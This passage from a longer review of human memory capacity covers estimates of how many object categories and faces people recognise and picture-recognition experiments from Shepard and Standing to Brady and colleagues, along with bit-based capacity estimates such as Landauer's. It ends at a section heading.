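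This figure is the number of possible combinations of parts, not the number of objects people know. Similarly, the 26 letters of the alphabet can form about 8 billion seven-letter strings, but that number is no measure of how many seven-letter words anybody knows. Biederman calculated that a person would have to learn 23,439 objects a day for 18 years to use up all the combinations. He argued that even 30,000 known objects would use only about one in 5,000 of them. Most known objects would then have no others close to them in shape, so two or three parts should usually be enough to identify one.

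He and two colleagues tested that prediction by showing 48 people line drawings of 36 common objects for a tenth of a second each, some with most of their parts missing. When people saw only three or four parts of an object that needed six or nine to look complete, they named it correctly almost 90% of the time. The result supports his claim that a few parts are enough to recognise an object, but the experiment used only 36 common objects, so it could not test how many objects people know.

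### Perona's proposal for a direct count

In the abstract of a 2006 talk, *How Many Categories Can you Recognize?*, Pietro Perona, who studies computer vision at the California Institute of Technology, called Biederman's figure the best estimate available. He objected, however, that Biederman had reached it indirectly, by counting words in a dictionary. He announced a method for estimating the number directly, which would also show how often each object and category occurs.

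If anything, the objection is too mild, because the dictionary accounts for only the first 1,600 or so, and Biederman assumed both the doubling and the multiplier of ten. A direct method would have to replace all three steps with observations of what people recognise by sight.

The abstract contains no total, but Perona did collect data that could contribute to one. In 2008, Spain and Perona measured which objects people consider important in a scene, in *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*. For each of 97 photographs that the artist Stephen Shore took on his travels around North America, they asked 25 people to name ten objects they saw. They plotted how the number of different objects rose as they added photographs, and found that people mentioned most of the objects only rarely. They used this to show how rich everyday scenes are and did not extend the curve to estimate how many kinds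 of object a person knows.

The collection was in any case too small to show how many kinds of objects people recognise. Spain (2011) reports in *Modeling and Predicting Object Attention in Natural Scenes* that the 25 viewers of each photograph together named between 16 and 40 different objects, 24 on average. Even if no object had appeared in more than one photograph, 97 photographs would have yielded only about 2,300 kinds. The actual number must have been far lower, since 22 of the photographs showed bedrooms. The methods ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, like the one Marti and colleagues used for variants of concepts, could produce a larger estimate from such lists, but only for the sorts of places that Shore photographed.

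When people are asked to name what they see, an object's absence from their list is also poor evidence that they don't know it. Two people's lists of ten objects for the same photograph had only 6.2 in common on average. In many photographs with a prominent central object, between 10% and 30% of viewers left that object out. Spain found that most of these omissions involved a person or a house, which every viewer can recognise. A direct count would need a recognition test with pictures of very many objects, and somebody would first have to decide which objects to include.

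### Later lists of objects

In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) compiled a list of objects for experiments on vision and memory. They started with about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions that other researchers had asked people to rate from 1 to 5 for concreteness, meaning how directly one can experience the thing through the senses. Of these, 8,671 were nouns rated at least 4. They then removed synonyms, vague words such as "equipment", and several classes of things, including places, people's roles, inner organs, extinct animals and objects identified by reading, such as newspapers. This left 3,397 words. Merging the remaining synonyms and splitting words with two meanings, such as "bat", produced 3,228 concepts.

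In the last step, ten online workers named the main object in a photograph of each concept, and ten more did the same for ambiguous cases. Hebart and colleagues dropped 1,374 concepts that too few workers had named as expected. For 706 of these, the workers used a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. For 630, their answers were inconsistent, and for 38, they named a whole object when the concept was one of its parts. The final list has 1,854 concepts.

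That is close to Biederman's 1,600, but partly by coincidence, because the two counts follow different rules. THINGS includes sand, coal and drinks, which Biederman left out as substances without a definite shape, and excludes newspapers, which he would presumably have counted. Hebart and colleagues say the list is incomplete.

The naming test also shrinks the list. Somebody who types "bird" may know that it is a blue jay. The 1,854 objects are those that people tend to call by the same name, and a single person can surely tell many more apart. Hebart and colleagues acknowledge that starting from nouns may favour areas with many words, such as food. They suggest that researchers could in theory avoid language by testing whether people can distinguish randomly chosen objects, but think this would be hard in practice.

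Their list also allows a rough adjustment to Biederman's multiplier of ten. About 67% of the objects are artificial and 33% natural. If artificial categories have ten visual types on average and natural ones have two, the overall average is a little over seven, and 3,000 categories would give about 22,000 types instead of 30,000. Both averages are assumptions, though they are consistent with Biederman's remark that natural categories vary less.

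Image collections for training computers suggest a lower ratio. According to *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the widely used ImageNet challenge has 1,000 categories, including over a hundred dog breeds, while MS COCO has 91 everyday ones. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) groups 1,860 ImageNet labels into 308 basic-level categories, or about six labels for each. Counting only the challenge's 1,000 categories gives about three. These ratios depend heavily on what the compilers chose to include, and the dog breeds inflate them. The 308 categories are also debatable, since they include "procyonid", the family that contains raccoons, which hardly anybody would use as an everyday name. A ratio of three to six would put Biederman's total at 9,000 to 18,000.

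*THINGSplus*, published in 2023, added further ratings and other information to the 1,854 concepts in the THINGS list. A study of brain recordings, *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, took its objects from the list and described them as basic-level categories. This is a little misleading, because Hebart and colleagues chose concepts by how people name them and chose not to restrict them to the basic level. The 1,854 is a useful minimum for the number of nameable kinds of object, but it is not a new estimate of how many a person can recognise.

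### How many faces people know

All these lists omit individuals. A dictionary of common nouns has one entry for "face" however many faces its reader knows, and THINGS has one concept for it. Biederman accepted in a footnote that people recognise thousands of faces, but he left them out of his figure of 30,000. He suspected that people know something is a face sooner than they know whose it is, and he thought that faces might have their own mechanisms in the brain. However, a person's knowledge of what their sister looks like is as much a part of long-term memory as their knowledge of lamps.

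In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) produced what they believed was the first estimate of how many faces people actually know, rather than how many they could remember. Before their study, the plausible range ran from the 100 to 250 people in a typical social network to the trillions of distinct face patterns in some forensic models.

The researchers counted a face as known only if a participant could recognise it in two different photographs. This separates knowing a face from remembering a particular picture. Participants did not need to know the person's name, so "school janitor" was an acceptable entry.

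The 25 participants were students in Glasgow and Aberdeen with an average age of 24. In the first session they spent an hour listing everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture or thought they would recognise, with headings such as family, colleagues, shop staff and fellow commuters as prompts. They listed 362 people on average, with 40 in the first five minutes and 21 in the last five. They spent another hour listing famous people whose faces they knew, and averaged 290. For these they received a small payment per name, which rose as the list grew.

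Since the participants had not run out after an hour, Jenkins and colleagues extended the downward trend in a straight line until it reached zero. For personal acquaintances, this happened at 145 minutes. When a rate falls in a straight line to zero at time T, the share of the total that a person has listed by 60 minutes is

1 − ((T − 60)/T)².

With T = 145 this is 66%, and dividing 362 by 0.66 gives a projected total of 549 acquaintances. For famous people the line reached zero at 120 minutes and the projected total was 395, which makes 944 faces in all that people could recall with unlimited time.

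Recall misses much of what people know, as Tulving and Pearlstone showed with lists of words, so the third stage measured how many more faces participants recognised than recalled. Twelve members of the laboratory spent three months listing 3,441 public figures, and the researchers found two photographs of each. Participants viewed one set of photographs in each of two sessions and reported which faces they recognised. They recognised about 1,145 faces in one set and 1,211 in the other, but only 775 in both. For every famous face on this list that participants had recalled, they recognised 4.62. Applying this ratio to the recalled total gave an average of 4,240 known faces, which Jenkins and colleagues rounded up to 5,000. (Multiplying 944 by 4.62 gives about 4,360. The difference may arise from averaging over individuals.) Individual estimates ranged from about 1,000 to 8,600.

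The best-supported number here is 775, which needs no extrapolation. It could still be somewhat too high, because the test contained only public figures and no strangers, whose faces would have helped detect false recognition as invented words do in a vocabulary test. Requiring a yes to both photographs guards against slips and passing impressions, but not against mistaking an unfamiliar public figure for someone the participant knows in both pictures.

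The straight-line projection is less certain, though it is probably not far off. In a pilot study, ten volunteers listed an average of 429 acquaintances each over five weeks, which Jenkins and colleagues regard as close to their projected 549. Using 429 instead would lower the final total to about 3,800, which is the same order of magnitude.

The estimate depends more on the ratio of 4.62 faces recognised for each one recalled. The researchers measured it on famous faces and then applied it to acquaintances, who make up 58% of the recalled total. If people recognise only two acquaintances for each one they recall, the estimate falls to about 2,900. It could just as well be higher, because most people have seen a great many classmates, neighbours and shop assistants whom they would never think to list. To defend this step, Jenkins and colleagues point out that people who recalled many acquaintances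 also tended to recall many famous people, and that people with prosopagnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising faces, struggle with both kinds. They also tried a looser rule, counting a face if participants recognised either photograph, and got an average of about 6,000 and a range of 1,500 to 15,000. They claim only to have found the right order of magnitude, and their data support that claim for young adults at university.

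Older adults may know more faces, since vocabulary seems to grow for decades and faces could accumulate in the same way, but this study did not follow anyone over time. Jenkins said in Medical Xpress' *Never forget a face?* (2018) that people might keep adding faces throughout their lives or might begin to forget some after a certain age. The differences between participants of similar age remain unexplained, though some people may pay more attention to faces or have met more people.

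If the estimate is roughly right, a student knows more faces than THINGS has nameable objects. The comparison is loose because the students had to recognise each face in two photographs but not name it, while the THINGS workers had to name each object, usually from a single photograph. Automatic face-recognition systems cover many more faces and may train on millions of identities.

Category counts also leave out the individual buildings, streets, pets and belongings that people recognise. Jenkins and colleagues suggest using their method for familiar places and objects. The resulting totals could not simply be added to a count of names, because the two overlap. Most people know their own prime minister by both face and name, although a commuter may know a fellow passenger only by face and a novelist only by name.

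## How many pictures people remember after one viewing

Jenkins and colleagues took care not to count memory for one particular picture of a face. Other psychologists have tried to measure memory for particular pictures. They show people a long series of pictures, usually once each, and later ask which ones they saw. In these experiments, unlike in counts of words or faces, the researcher knows exactly what each person had the chance to learn.

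### From 612 pictures to 10,000

In 1967, Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each and tested them immediately with pairs of pictures, one old and one new. They chose the old picture 98% of the time. In similar tests with single words and short sentences, people scored 90% and 88%. Three years later, Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 photographs for five or ten seconds each. Their viewers still chose correctly about 90% of the time, an average of a day and a half after seeing each picture.

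Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, recounts both experiments and notes that neither could show how the number of pictures people remember changes with the number they see. He showed separate groups of students sets of 20 to 10,000 pictures, each picture for five seconds. He drew them from 11,000 slides that he compared to competent snapshots. The five students with the largest set saw 2,000 slides a day for five days, then took a test of 160 pairs after the last session. They averaged 83% correct.

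Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If a person remembers a share k of the pictures and guesses right on half of the others, their score p will be

p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.83, k is 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.66, so Standing estimated that the students had retained about 6,600 of the 10,000 pictures. Since there were only five students, the estimate has a standard error of about 340 pictures. Another five students saw 4,000 pictures and scored slightly worse (81%) than the group who saw 10,000, presumably because the students differed.

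The correction treats every picture as either remembered or forgotten. But memories can be vague, and a vague memory may lead to the right choice in one pair but not in another. It is therefore safer to read 6,600 as the number of definite memories that would produce the same score.

Standing tested the correction by offering more choices. With m pictures to choose from, the formula becomes k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1). If the correction works, the estimate should stay the same as m rises, even though the raw score falls. Four students saw sets of 100 pictures, each picture for two seconds, and then picked the one they had seen from among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The estimated number retained stayed between 87 and 97, with no trend. For words it was between 57 and 75. These results match the formula's prediction, though four students is a very small sample.

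Across all the set sizes, the number of pictures retained (M) rose with the number shown (S) roughly as

M = 1.2 × S^0.93.

Each doubling of the pictures shown therefore multiplied the number retained by about 1.9. The share retained fell slowly but the total kept rising, so Standing found no sign of a limit. People remembered striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth or a crashed plane, better than ordinary ones. Two days after seeing 1,000 items of one kind, students had retained about 880 striking pictures, 770 ordinary pictures or 615 words.

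Standing extended the line for striking pictures to a million and calculated that people would retain 731,400 of them. This figure is little more than an illustration, because he had tested striking pictures only in sets of up to 1,000. At 2,000 a day, a million would also take 500 days to show, and people would forget many of the early ones in that time. But his method may have underestimated what people can retain. He tried the five days of viewing himself, found them "extremely gruelling and unpleasant", and thought tiredness might explain some of the decline with larger sets.

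Standing's students could recall far fewer items than they could recognise. Ten students saw 200 pictures and then had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could in writing. They described about 52 correctly, but their score on a recognition test implied that they had retained 175. Other students who saw 200 printed words recalled about 25 and retained about 135.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Standing tested a gifted mathematician who reported having almost no visual imagery. He retained only about 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures, fewer than the 375 words he retained from a set of the same size, and did worse than several hundred other people Standing had tested. In *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026) found that people who are better at telling similar objects apart also tend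 to be better at remembering where objects appeared.

### Whether people remember the details

In Standing's test, the new picture in each pair came at random from the same collection, so it usually showed something very different. A viewer who remembered only that there had been a wedding could choose the wedding picture over one of a beach. Many psychologists suspected that people stored little more than this, partly because people often miss large changes in what they are looking at. In some experiments, participants failed to notice that the person they were talking to had been replaced.

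Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, tested this suspicion by controlling what the new picture showed. Fourteen adults aged 20 to 35 looked at pictures of 2,500 everyday objects, nearly all of different kinds, each on a plain background. Each picture appeared for three seconds, and the session lasted about five and a half hours, including breaks. The researchers told the viewers to try to remember all the details.

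After a ten-minute break, each viewer saw 300 pairs of pictures and had to choose the one they had seen before in each pair. The new pictures, called foils, were of three types, shown in random order. Some showed a kind of object the viewers had not seen. Others showed a different example of the same kind, such as another coffee mug, so viewers who remembered only that there had been a mug would have to guess. The rest showed the same object in a different state or pose, such as a door now open instead of closed. Viewers could not prepare by memorising one telling detail, because they did not know which objects the test would include or what the foils would be.

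The viewers chose correctly in 92.5% of pairs when the alternative was an object of a new kind, 87.6% when it was another example of the same kind and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different state. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 85%, 75% and 74%. If the tested objects were typical of the full set, the viewers remembered about 1,900 of the 2,500 objects in enough detail to tell them from a close alternative.

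The researchers also included 396 repeated pictures in the series and asked viewers to press a key whenever they noticed one. Viewers caught 96% of the repeats and wrongly pressed the key for only 1.3% of new pictures. They missed hardly any repeats when fewer than 64 other pictures had come in between, and they still caught about 80% after 1,023 other pictures, more than an hour later. Viewers judged these pictures one at a time, so the high scores do not depend entirely on having two pictures to compare. However, nearly every object was of a different kind, so viewers could spot a repeat by remembering only its kind, and these results are not evidence that they remembered details.

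Brady and colleagues say their data don't show that people have anything like photographic memory. A viewer in the test needs only enough detail to choose between two mugs, and may be wrong about everything else. The conditions were also favourable, with attentive viewers, uncluttered pictures and almost no two objects of the same kind.

### Why similar pictures are harder to remember

In a 2007 study, Vogt and Magnussen showed people more than 400 photographs of doors. People could tell a door they had seen from a new one about 85% of the time. The score dropped by 20% when the researchers edited out everything around the doors, such as lamps, signs in windows and features of the walls, so much of what people had remembered was the surroundings.

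Two years after the experiment with 2,500 objects, Konkle, Brady and colleagues measured how much similar pictures interfere with one another in memory, in *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*. Eighteen adults saw 2,800 pictures, again for three seconds each. They saw 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples of each kind of object. The test paired the first example they had seen of a kind with another of the same kind that they had not seen.

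When people had seen only one example of a kind of object, they chose correctly 88.6% of the time, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points with each doubling of the number of examples. After they had seen 16 backpacks or 16 apples, it was 82%. Konkle and colleagues compare this with the drop from 91% to 83% between the experiments with about 2,500 and 10,000 pictures. Adding 15 more objects of the same kind lowered accuracy about as much as adding 7,500 assorted pictures.

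The first of 16 backpacks probably appeared earlier in the session than a single example of some other kind would have, so part of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. But the viewers also watched for repeats, and the researchers controlled how many pictures came between a picture and its repeat. The more examples of a kind viewers had seen, the more often they missed a repeat. They also mistook new examples for old ones more often, 0.2% of the time for the first example of a kind and 6.4% when they had already seen 16.

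Interference was worse for some kinds of object than for others. Konkle and colleagues suspected that this depended on how many sorts of the object people recognise. People recognise many sorts of car but few sorts of coffee mug, even though mugs come in many colours. They asked other people to look at 17 examples of each of 200 kinds of object and rate, from 1 to 5, how much the examples varied in colour, shape and sort. Examples that varied more in sort interfered slightly less with one another (a correlation of 0.15). Variation in colour and shape was almost unrelated to interference (correlations of −0.02 and 0.04).

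To check whether poor ratings of colour and shape could explain this result, the researchers had six people search for a particular object among others of the same kind. The six found the object much faster when the colours varied more, but the number of sorts did not affect their speed. So the colour ratings predicted how easily people could find an object, but not how well they remembered it.

The correlation of 0.15 is small, although Konkle and colleagues calculate that the number of sorts accounts for about 13% of the differences in interference that their noisy data could have explained. They also asked people to rate how much the examples varied in overall appearance, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.10 with interference. With 200 kinds of object, chance alone can shift a correlation by about 0.07, so 0.10 and 0.15 are not clearly different. The researchers attribute the 0.10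 to objects of different sorts also tending to look different, which is plausible, since the correlation fell to 0.01 when people rated the pictures upside down. The evidence against colour and shape as causes of the interference is strong, and stronger than the evidence against appearance in general.

Konkle and colleagues note that how many sorts of an object a person can tell apart depends on their experience with it. If they are right about the cause, someone who knows a lot about cars should remember more pictures of cars than someone who sees them all as just cars. They averaged their results across people, so they could not test this directly.

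### The dispute over the test

Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015), in *Massive memory revisited*, argued that the pair test makes memory look more detailed than it is. They compared it to a multiple-choice exam, where a student who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can still pick Astana by ruling out Paris, London and Buenos Aires. Similarly, a viewer with a hazy memory of the old picture may choose it because the other one looks new. A viewer who sees one picture alone and has to say whether it is old or new can't make that comparison.

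The same 28 people took both tests after seeing 910 different pictures for three seconds each. On the pair test, they scored 88% when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 75% when it showed another example of the same kind and 73% when it showed the same object in a different state. When the test pictures appeared one at a time, people recognised only 60% of the old ones. To allow for people's tendency to call pictures new, the researchers took the share of new pictures that people called new and subtracted the share of old pictures that they called new. This left 53%, 35% and 34% for the three types of new picture.

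Cunningham and colleagues then compared how much scores dropped when the test required more detail. On the pair test, scores were 14% lower for another example and 17% lower for a changed object than for a new kind of object. On the single-picture test, they were 32% and 38% lower. The researchers concluded that memory for object details is less reliable than the earlier experiments had suggested, and that people rely heavily on the gist.

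This comparison is flawed because someone with no memory would score 50% on the pair test and 0% on the single-picture test. Correcting the pair scores for guessing gives 76%, 50% and 46%. The drops from the first score are then 34% and 39%, almost the same as on the single-picture test.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well people tell old items from new ones that is meant to be comparable across tests. For foils of a new kind, d′ was 1.66 on the pair test and 1.64 on the single-picture test. The same calculation from their published averages gives about 0.95 and 0.93 when the foil was another example of the same kind, and 0.87 and 0.89 when it was the same object in a changed form. The single-picture test gives lower percentages, but there is little sign that people retained less detail than the pair test implied.

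The difference between the two experiments that used the same test is more important. Cunningham and colleagues' viewers saw just over a third as many pictures as Brady and colleagues' viewers, but did much worse on details. The table shows how many pictures each group retained, assuming the tested pictures were typical.

| Experiment | Pictures shown | New picture in the pair | Correct | Retained, after correction |
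|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard | 612 | another from the collection | 98% | 590 |
| Standing, Conezio and Haber | 2,560 | another from the collection | about 90% | about 2,050 |
| Standing | 10,000 | another from the collection | 83% | 6,600 |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | new kind of object | 92.5% | 2,130 |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | another example | 87.6% | 1,880 |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,500 | same object, changed | 87.2% | 1,860 |
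| Cunningham and colleagues | 910 | new kind of object | 88% | 690 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 910 | another example | 75% | 455 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 910 | same object, changed | 73% | 420 |

Samples of 14 and 28 people could differ by chance, or in how hard the people tried. Estimates of how many details people retain from one viewing can differ by a third between two very similar experiments, so the 75% that Brady and colleagues found is not a fixed property of human memory.

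Other researchers prefer the pair test because it depends less on people's confidence. Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017), in *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, argue that it is the more sensitive measure of memory. They showed 40 students a rapid stream of 120 object pictures with words printed over them. Each picture appeared twice, for half a second each time. The students watched for repeated words, and nobody told them to expect a memory test. Earlier studies of this kind had used single pictures and found no memory for the ignored pictures. After correction for guessing, the students remembered 47.5% of the pictures on the pair test when the foil was a new kind of object, 25% when it was another example of the same kind, and 20% when it was a changed version of the same object.

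The students said they were guessing on 77% of the immediate test. On those answers alone, their corrected score for new kinds of object was still 26%. This may explain why the earlier studies found nothing, since people who feel that they remember nothing may call every picture new when they see it alone, but still choose correctly between two. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests may give people access to different information in memory. They also cite a patient with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, who did poorly on single pictures but about as well as other people when she had several to choose from.

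The pair test seems better for estimating how much people store, if the score is corrected for guessing. The single-picture test is closer to what people need in everyday life, where someone who sees a suitcase at the airport has to decide whether it is theirs without seeing it next to a foil.

### Everyday viewing and the passage of time

People don't usually look at each thing for three seconds with instructions to remember it. In the May 2026 conference poster *During less engaging encoding conditions visual long-term memory is more limited*, Dayan, Kreichman and Gilaie-Dotan used Brady and colleagues' pictures in much less engaging conditions. People who had seen 60 pictures chose the right one from a pair 91% of the time when the other picture was not similar and 86% when it was. People who had seen 180 pictures and had to choose from six were right 55% of the time when the other pictures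 were not similar and 41% when they were.

Part of the gap between these two comparisons is due to guessing, which succeeds half the time with two pictures but only one time in six with six. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 82% and 72% for 60 pictures, and 46% and 29% for 180. Even when the foils were not similar, people retained only about 83 of the 180 pictures, while Brady and colleagues' viewers retained 85% of a set nearly 14 times as large. The poster suggests that the famous results show what people can remember when they try, and overestimate what they remember of pictures they merely come across.

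How well people remember an object probably depends at least as much on what they do with it as on whether they try to remember it. Kristjánsson and Draschkow (2021), in *Keeping it real*, cite experiments in which people remembered objects they had used in a natural task more reliably than objects they had deliberately memorised. In *The lower bounds of massive memory*, Draschkow, Reinecke, Cunningham and colleagues asked people to spot distorted objects among normal ones and then gave them a surprise memory test. People recognised the objects at better than chance levels, even when they had to tell them apart from other objects of the same kind or from the same objects in a different state.

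Few of these experiments followed memory for more than a few days. Standing's 10,000-picture group did equally well on pictures they had seen that day and on pictures from up to four days earlier. Standing cautioned that the students may have been more tired when they saw the later pictures, which could have hidden some forgetting of the earlier ones. His tests with 1,000 striking pictures show forgetting more clearly. Students tested immediately after seeing them had retained about 992, and those tested two days later had retained about 880.

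People forget pictures faster when they haven't paid attention to them. Kuhbandner and colleagues tested half of their pictures for the first time after 24 hours, and the score for new kinds of object fell from 47.5% to 20.5%. The score was 37% for pictures that the students had seen again in the first test. Some traces may last much longer. The researchers cite studies in which people processed a picture more easily months or years after seeing it briefly, although that is a weaker sign of memory than choosing it from a pair. Brady and colleagues tested their viewers the same day, so their results don't show how many of the 1,900 detailed memories would have survived a week.

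### What people already know

The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes work by Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski, who asked how much these scores depend on people understanding what they see. They cut pictures of objects in half and turned one half upside down, which kept the colours and most of the shapes but made it harder to say what the pictures showed. Viewers saw hundreds of pictures, some intact and some altered. They recognised the altered ones only about 65% of the time, or 30% after the correction for guessing, and did better with the intact ones.

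Viewers also had to say which way each object had faced, and scored below 55% for both types of picture, where guessing would give 50%. Seeing each picture for only half a second may have lowered all the scores, but the result still contrasts with the high scores for objects in a different state. People seem to retain the details that mean something to them. Whether a door is open or closed affects what a person can do with it, but the direction a violin faces rarely matters.

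Meaning also helps to explain which intact pictures people remember. When Shoval, Gronau and colleagues showed people 200 pictures of real objects, people were more likely to remember the objects that seemed more meaningful (*Objects’ perceived meaningfulness predicts both subjective memorability judgments and actual memory performance*).

Children do well on these tests too. In *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood*, Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues (2017) showed 116 pictures, including a few repeats, to 48 children aged four or six, and told them only to look for repeats. On a later pair test, the children scored between 86% and 98%, depending on their age and the type of wrong picture in the pair, and the six-year-olds did no better overall than the four-year-olds. This suggests that people don't need decades of practice to store detailed pictures. It doesn't show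 that they can do it without concepts, because the researchers had replaced pictures that young children might not recognise, such as swapping a contact lens case for a cupcake. The children also saw less than a twentieth as many pictures as the adults did, so they may have been far from their limit.

The number of pictures people remember can be very different from the number of concepts they know. Retaining 6,600 pictures doesn't require 6,600 concepts, because each picture can be remembered as a combination of a few concepts. Standing's students described the pictures they recalled in about six words, such as "Train crossing a trestle". Somebody with only 1,000 concepts could form about 166 million different sets of three, far more than they would need to tell 10,000 pictures apart.

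Brady and colleagues' experiment sets a minimum for how many pictures an attentive adult can store after seeing each one once, when most of them show things the adult already knows. It doesn't measure how many such things there are. Its 2,500 objects outnumber the 1,854 nameable objects on the THINGS list, and nearly all were of different kinds, but the researchers chose them by searching image collections and didn't ask the viewers whether they knew what each one was.

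## How many bits people remember, estimated from behaviour

A count of remembered pictures gives a vague memory the same weight as a detailed one. Several researchers have tried to account for this difference by estimating how many bits people must have stored to perform as well as they do.

### Three ways to reach a billion bits

Landauer's estimates in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) were around 10^9 bits. He calculated how much lasting information people take in over a lifetime, allowed for how much they lose, and analysed how much information adults need for what they do from memory.

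To estimate how fast people take in information, Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Researchers had tested them minutes to days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. According to Merkle, Landauer often used the difference in scores between people who had seen the material and those who had not, which removes what anybody could have guessed.

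A made-up example shows how such a difference becomes a number of bits. Suppose that people who haven't read a passage get half of the true/false questions about it right, and people who have read it get 90% right. Someone who is right with probability p is still uncertain by

−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits per question. That is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%, so reading the passage was worth 0.53 bits per question. If it took 100 unrelated questions to cover the passage, and people read it in 30 seconds, they retained 53 bits at a rate of about 1.8 bits per second. The result depends on how well the questions cover what people learned. A detail that nobody asks about adds nothing to the total, even if every reader remembers it.

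Merkle reports that people retained very nearly two bits per second whatever the material. Landauer calculated that the picture experiments required 10 to 14 bits per picture, and Standing showed most of his pictures for five seconds, which gives a similar rate of 2 to 2.8 bits per second. Over the 1.7 billion waking seconds of an eighty-year life, two bits per second would add up to 3.4 × 10^9 bits, or about 425 megabytes.

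People forget some of this. If they take in *a* bits a year and lose a fixed share λ of their store each year, then after T years they hold

M = (a/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT)).

At two bits per second for sixteen hours a day, *a* is about 42 million bits a year. The table shows the total at age 80 for several example rates of forgetting, not rates Landauer measured.

| Time in which a person loses half of what they have stored | Bits held at age 80 |
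|---|---|
| no loss | 3.4 × 10^9 |
| 40 years | 1.8 × 10^9 |
| 20 years | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 5 years | 0.3 × 10^9 |

Forgetting therefore has a limited effect on the estimate. Even someone who lost half of their stored information every five years would end up within a factor of about three of 10^9 bits. The formula also implies that the total levels off with age. If memories have a half-life of 20 years, a 40-year-old already holds 80% of what they will hold at 80.

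But a single rate of loss can't describe both the first days after learning and the decades that follow. Standing's students forgot about 11% of their striking pictures in two days, and at that rate they would have forgotten half within two weeks. Landauer therefore needed rates of loss from what he called very long-term memory. For the same reason, an intake rate measured minutes after learning may be too high to use for a lifetime total.

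In *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi describe a study in which Landauer used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew. He calculated that a code for the sound of each word would take 30 to 50 bits. A 20-year-old knows 42,000 words by the Ghent count, so the sounds of those words would take between 1.3 and 2.1 million bits, or about 0.2% of the billion bits that Landauer estimated people remember.

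Mollica and Piantadosi say that all of Landauer's estimates converged on the same order of magnitude. But the totals with and without forgetting both start from the same rate of intake, so only the analysis of adult performance gives a separate check.

### When two pictures share a code

Landauer's figure of 10 to 14 bits per picture comes from a simple model of recognition. The model assumes that memory stores each picture as a random string of zeros and ones, its code, so similar pictures are no more likely to share a code than dissimilar ones. At the test, the viewer sees an old picture and a new one and checks whether each one's code is in memory. The old picture's code is always there, and the new picture's usually isn't. If the new picture's code happens to match that of a picture the viewer has seen, both pictures look old and the viewer has to guess.

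Longer codes make matches rarer. A code of b bits has 2^b possible values, so after N pictures the chance that a new one matches at least one of them is about 1 − e^(−N/2^b). Half of the guesses go wrong, so the share of correct choices is

p = 1 − ½ × (1 − e^(−N/2^b)).

A researcher who knows N and p can solve this for b. Brady and colleagues showed viewers 2,500 objects, and the viewers chose correctly about 92% of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object. Remembering the objects this accurately requires about 14,300 possible codes, or 2^13.8, which matches the 13.8 bits per object that Brady and colleagues report.

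They then extended the model to details by adding bits to the 13.8 that identify the kind of object. The added bits record which example it was and what state it was in. Two bits can distinguish four examples. One time in four, a different mug would have the same two bits as the original, and the viewer would have to guess. Half of those guesses would be wrong, giving 12.5% errors and 87.5% correct answers. The viewers' scores on both tests of detail were within half a percentage point of that, so by this model each kind of detail needs 2.0 bits. The total is 13.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 17.8 bits per object.

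A code of 17.8 bits has about 228,000 possible values, which is how many there must be for 2,500 objects to share codes as rarely as they did. This is the number of possible codes, not the number of bits or objects remembered, just as a town with five-digit telephone numbers has 100,000 possible numbers however few telephones it has. At 17.8 bits each, the codes for all 2,500 objects would take up 44,500 bits, or less than six kilobytes.

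How large the improvement looks also depends on the unit. Brady and colleagues say that memory for details raises their lower bound by an order of magnitude, from about 14,000 codes to about 228,000, but in bits per object the increase is 29%.

The length of the code depends on the experiment as well as on the viewers. With accuracy held at 92%, 100 pictures would need only 9.2 bits each, and every doubling of the set adds one bit. Mollica and Piantadosi mention an estimate of 10.43 bits, or about 1,400 codes, for children aged four and six. This doesn't mean that children have a tenth of an adult's memory, because Ferrara and colleagues showed children of those ages only 116 pictures, and a series that short can produce a long code only if nearly every answer is right.

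Results from adults vary too. Cunningham and colleagues' viewers did much the same task for less time, seeing just over a third as many pictures. For them, the same calculation gives 11.7 bits for the kind of object, 1.0 for the example and 0.9 for the state. The total is 13.6 bits, or about 12,000 codes instead of 228,000.

A memory could give exactly the same answers with fewer bits than the model uses. The model lists 2,500 codes of 13.8 bits each, which takes 34,500 bits. A checklist of all 14,300 possible codes, with a tick for each one that had occurred, would take one bit per code. That is 14,300 bits in all, or 5.7 bits per picture. The figure of 13.8 bits therefore depends on how the pictures are stored, and so does any total in bits calculated from it.

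Brady and colleagues caution that their bits don't measure how much visual information a person remembers. Someone who remembered 80% of 100 landscape photographs would get the same code length as someone who remembered 80% of 100 coloured letters, although a landscape contains much more to remember. Measuring the visual information would require knowing how the brain encodes a picture, and nobody does. Brady and colleagues use the calculation to show how fast any estimate of capacity grows with the detail stored for each object.

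### What people remember and what they could remember

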